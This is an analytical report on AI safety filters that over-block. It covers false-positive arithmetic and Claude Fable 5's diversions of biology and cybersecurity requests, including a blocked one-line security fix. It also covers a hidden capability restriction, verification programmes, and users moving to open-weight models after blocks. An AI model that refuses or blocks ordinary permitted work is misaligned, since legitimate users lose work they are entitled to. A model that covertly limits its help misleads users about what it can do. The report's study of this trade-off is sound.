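Tests made of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones exaggerate how often ordinary users are refused. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models refused 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from real users. Some of the refused prompts may have been harmful. *PGuard* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba, reports that filters wrongly flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of real harmless queries.

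Nearly all requests are harmless, so a filter that wrongly blocks even 4% of those blocks many harmless requests. The table shows what such a filter would do to a million requests if it also correctly blocked 95% of harmful ones, using invented figures for how common harmful requests are.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks for each harmful one |
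|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 39,600 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 39,960 | 42 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 39,996 | 421 |

Whether 421 mistakes are too many depends on the harm the filter is meant to prevent. That many would be unreasonable for a filter against insults, but perhaps acceptable for one against biological weapons.

A second check can improve the ratio. In one set-up the Alibaba researchers describe, a fast filter screens every request and a slower, more accurate model checks only those the filter flags. If the second model releases 90% of the harmless requests it checks and 5% of the harmful ones, the 42 in the middle row falls to about 4.

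Small tests can't show that a filter is accurate enough for rare harms. Anthropic reports that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons detected 94.8% of them in a preliminary test on synthetic conversations, with no false positives. If such a test included 150 harmless conversations, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations could still produce no false positives. In a million real conversations, that classifier could wrongly flag about 20,000, perhaps while catching a handful of harmful ones.

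An average also doesn't show how blocked requests are spread across legitimate users. A 4% rate could mean that every user loses one request in 25, or that one user in 25 loses all of them.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost every question about biology and many about cybersecurity. The system sent each blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

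Diverting a request to Opus 4.8 hurts the user less than refusing it, since the user still gets an answer from what had been Anthropic's best generally available model a day earlier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that went to Opus 4.8. Its overall score was 22.0%, which implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. The difference in pass rates is only a rough measure of the loss, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

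Security professionals complained at once about Fable's guardrails. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). In a public letter reported by CyberScoop, researchers also called the filters far more sensitive than those on rival models.

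Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the filters can make only requests that were probably harmless anyway, and has to get much further to make dangerous ones.

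The margin grew again within weeks. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Before restoring access on 1 July, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Yet Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. By that account, blocking the technique interrupted programmers more often but kept very little from attackers, so *e* × (1 − *s*) was close to zero for this behaviour. The new filter may stop other things too.

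Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a retrained filter diverted about 85% fewer biology questions away from Fable 5 in its tests. The company had rewritten the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. Most questions about symptoms or lab results now reach the model, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many more it misses.

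Anthropic could evidently have avoided most of the original blocking with two more months of work. It argues that it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. That argument is fair for users outside biology, and biologists lost little compared with having no Fable 5 at all.

A separate dispute concerned a restriction that users couldn't see. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 less helpful for building frontier AI models and disclosed this only in a 319-page technical document, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected 0.03% of traffic. After AI researchers protested, including some who usually support the company, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible within two days. The Next Web notes in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026)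 that the restriction itself stayed in place.

The Next Web also says Fable 5's other filters divert requests quietly. But Anthropic promised in its launch post to tell users whenever the cybersecurity, biology or distillation filters intervened (distillation means training a rival model on Fable's answers). Goldman also reports that those interventions were visible.

The hidden restriction caused problems well beyond the 0.03%. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model was weak at the task or had been restricted, and neither could the many users whom the restriction never affected.

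### A developer who wouldn't apply

In November 2026 a software engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product the engineer was working on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. In an angry post, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer objected to the exemption process as much as to the block. To be exempted from the safeguards, the engineer would have to wait several business days, give up any exemption from data retention and hand over an identity document, with no guarantee of approval.

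The programme's terms mostly support this. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in a version updated on 6 October, requires a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic can reject applicants, but they may reapply after seven days. It aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier, Defense Access, within two days, down from seven business days in what appears to be an earlier version. The complaint about data is only partly right. The programme normally requires Anthropic to retain customers' data, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work.

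The blocks seem to have had two different causes. Anthropic counts fixing simple or already identified flaws as harmless work that Fable 5's filters shouldn't block, so blocking a one-line fix looks like an error. (The post doesn't name the model, and other Claude models have somewhat different filters.) But the engineer also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploit code to target the company's services. Anthropic blocks exploit development on purpose, because an attacker could send the same request.

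Anthropic says it requires data retention so it can look for misuse by people who have fewer filters, and identity checks to reduce the risk that an approved customer passes the access on. Applicants must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. This makes sense because a stolen account with weaker filters would be valuable to a criminal.

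Approval is easier for some applicants than for others. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom the filters blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It suggests that early approvals went to people with published work and a clear link to an organisation. An engineer who looks after one company's product may have no papers or conference talks to show, despite being the person best placed to fix that product.

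In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme to the checks banks run on customers and wonders whether its purpose is safety or legal protection. It could well serve both purposes.

### Complaints with an unclear cause

Like incident reports, complaints can't show how common a problem is, because developers with no trouble have no reason to post. A survey could estimate how many developers loosen or switch off a filter, and why, if it drew a random sample from a provider's customer list. A survey that recruited from a forum thread about refusals would greatly overestimate that number, and a company that sells filters would have a stake in the result if it ran the survey.

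People may also blame the wrong safeguard for a refusal. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reported that an application on Microsoft's cloud was refusing ordinary requests, such as booking a medical appointment. Mujtaba had already set the violence and self-harm filters to block only high-severity content. Other forum users suggested that the model itself or another filter was causing the refusals, and a Microsoft moderator recommended applying for permission to disable filtering. Moving the application to a different data-centre region finally solved the problem. One participant guessed that an overloaded server had been sending a refusal in place of an error message, in which case disabling the filters would not have helped.

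Reports that Google tightened the filters in its Gemini app in August 2026 are too weak to rely on. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, links an update in late August to blocked fiction and a fall in the app's rating from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. Its evidence is mostly forum posts, and the rating may have fallen because people disliked something else in the update. The article is also dated 8 September but cites a user's report from 9 September, which it elsewhere dates to 9 August. Sending the same prompts to the app before and after an update would be a much better test.

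### Matching the remedy to the mistake

The quickest remedy for a developer is an adjustable threshold, which they can change without anyone's permission. Loosening it helps when the filter is too strict for the product, such as a crime-writing app. It doesn't affect refusals that come from the model, and it lets through additional harmful requests along with the harmless ones.

Verified access suits requests that are dangerous from some people and useful from others. No classifier can determine from the text alone whether the person testing an exploit owns the server. Anthropic has a verified-access programme for the life sciences, and OpenAI limits a model with fewer refusals to vetted security professionals, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

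Verification is the wrong remedy for plain errors. A programmer shouldn't have to prove their identity to fix a bug, and the biology update removed most diversions without requiring verification. Anthropic warns that even approved users may still have some requests blocked by mistake, and in an email to a programme member it offers a form for reporting these blocks.

Verified access also works badly for downstream developers. Approval covers a company's internal security work, and the company must apply again for each service it sells. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for services that let customers prompt the model directly, such as security chatbots, so these services get the strict default even if their developers are trustworthy.

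Microsoft's approval route, by contrast, covers a customer's entire use of the filter. This is simpler for the developer, but it removes the filter for everyone who uses the product, including people nobody has checked.

Clear error messages help legitimate users with the least downside. Mujtaba would have known whether to change the filter, the model or the region if the message had named the layer responsible. More detail can help attackers work out which wording gets through, but a provider can name the layer without explaining what triggered the error.

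### Whether blocked users switch to unsafeguarded models

The engineer in the November post solved the problem by moving to open-weight models. One of them, GLM-5.3, was used to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check the repair. Strictness did drive this user away, but the ordinary GLM-5.3 was apparently permissive enough, so the engineer didn't turn to an uncensored model. The post mentions uncensored models only to argue that criminals use them.

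When a legitimate user leaves, the direct result may be good, as it was here. But the provider loses a customer and some of its ability to spot misuse, because it no longer monitors that customer's requests. The greater danger is probably that developers who leave over one blocked task will gradually build everything else, including products for the public, on a model with fewer safeguards.

The growth of uncensored models is weak evidence that strict filters make many users leave for other models, since applications built on them began to multiply a year before Fable 5's filters. People who can't get what they want from a provider don't always switch models, either. The Next Web reports that developers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, buy access through unofficial resellers.

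Anthropic could use changes it has already made to test whether strict filters drive users away. The August update removed most diversions for everyday biology questions and left the cybersecurity filters alone. If strict filters do drive people away, users who had often triggered the biology filter should have become more active after the update, relative to users who had often triggered the cybersecurity filters. Usage records wouldn't show which models returning users had used in the meantime or whether those models had any safeguards, so Anthropic would have to ask some of those users.
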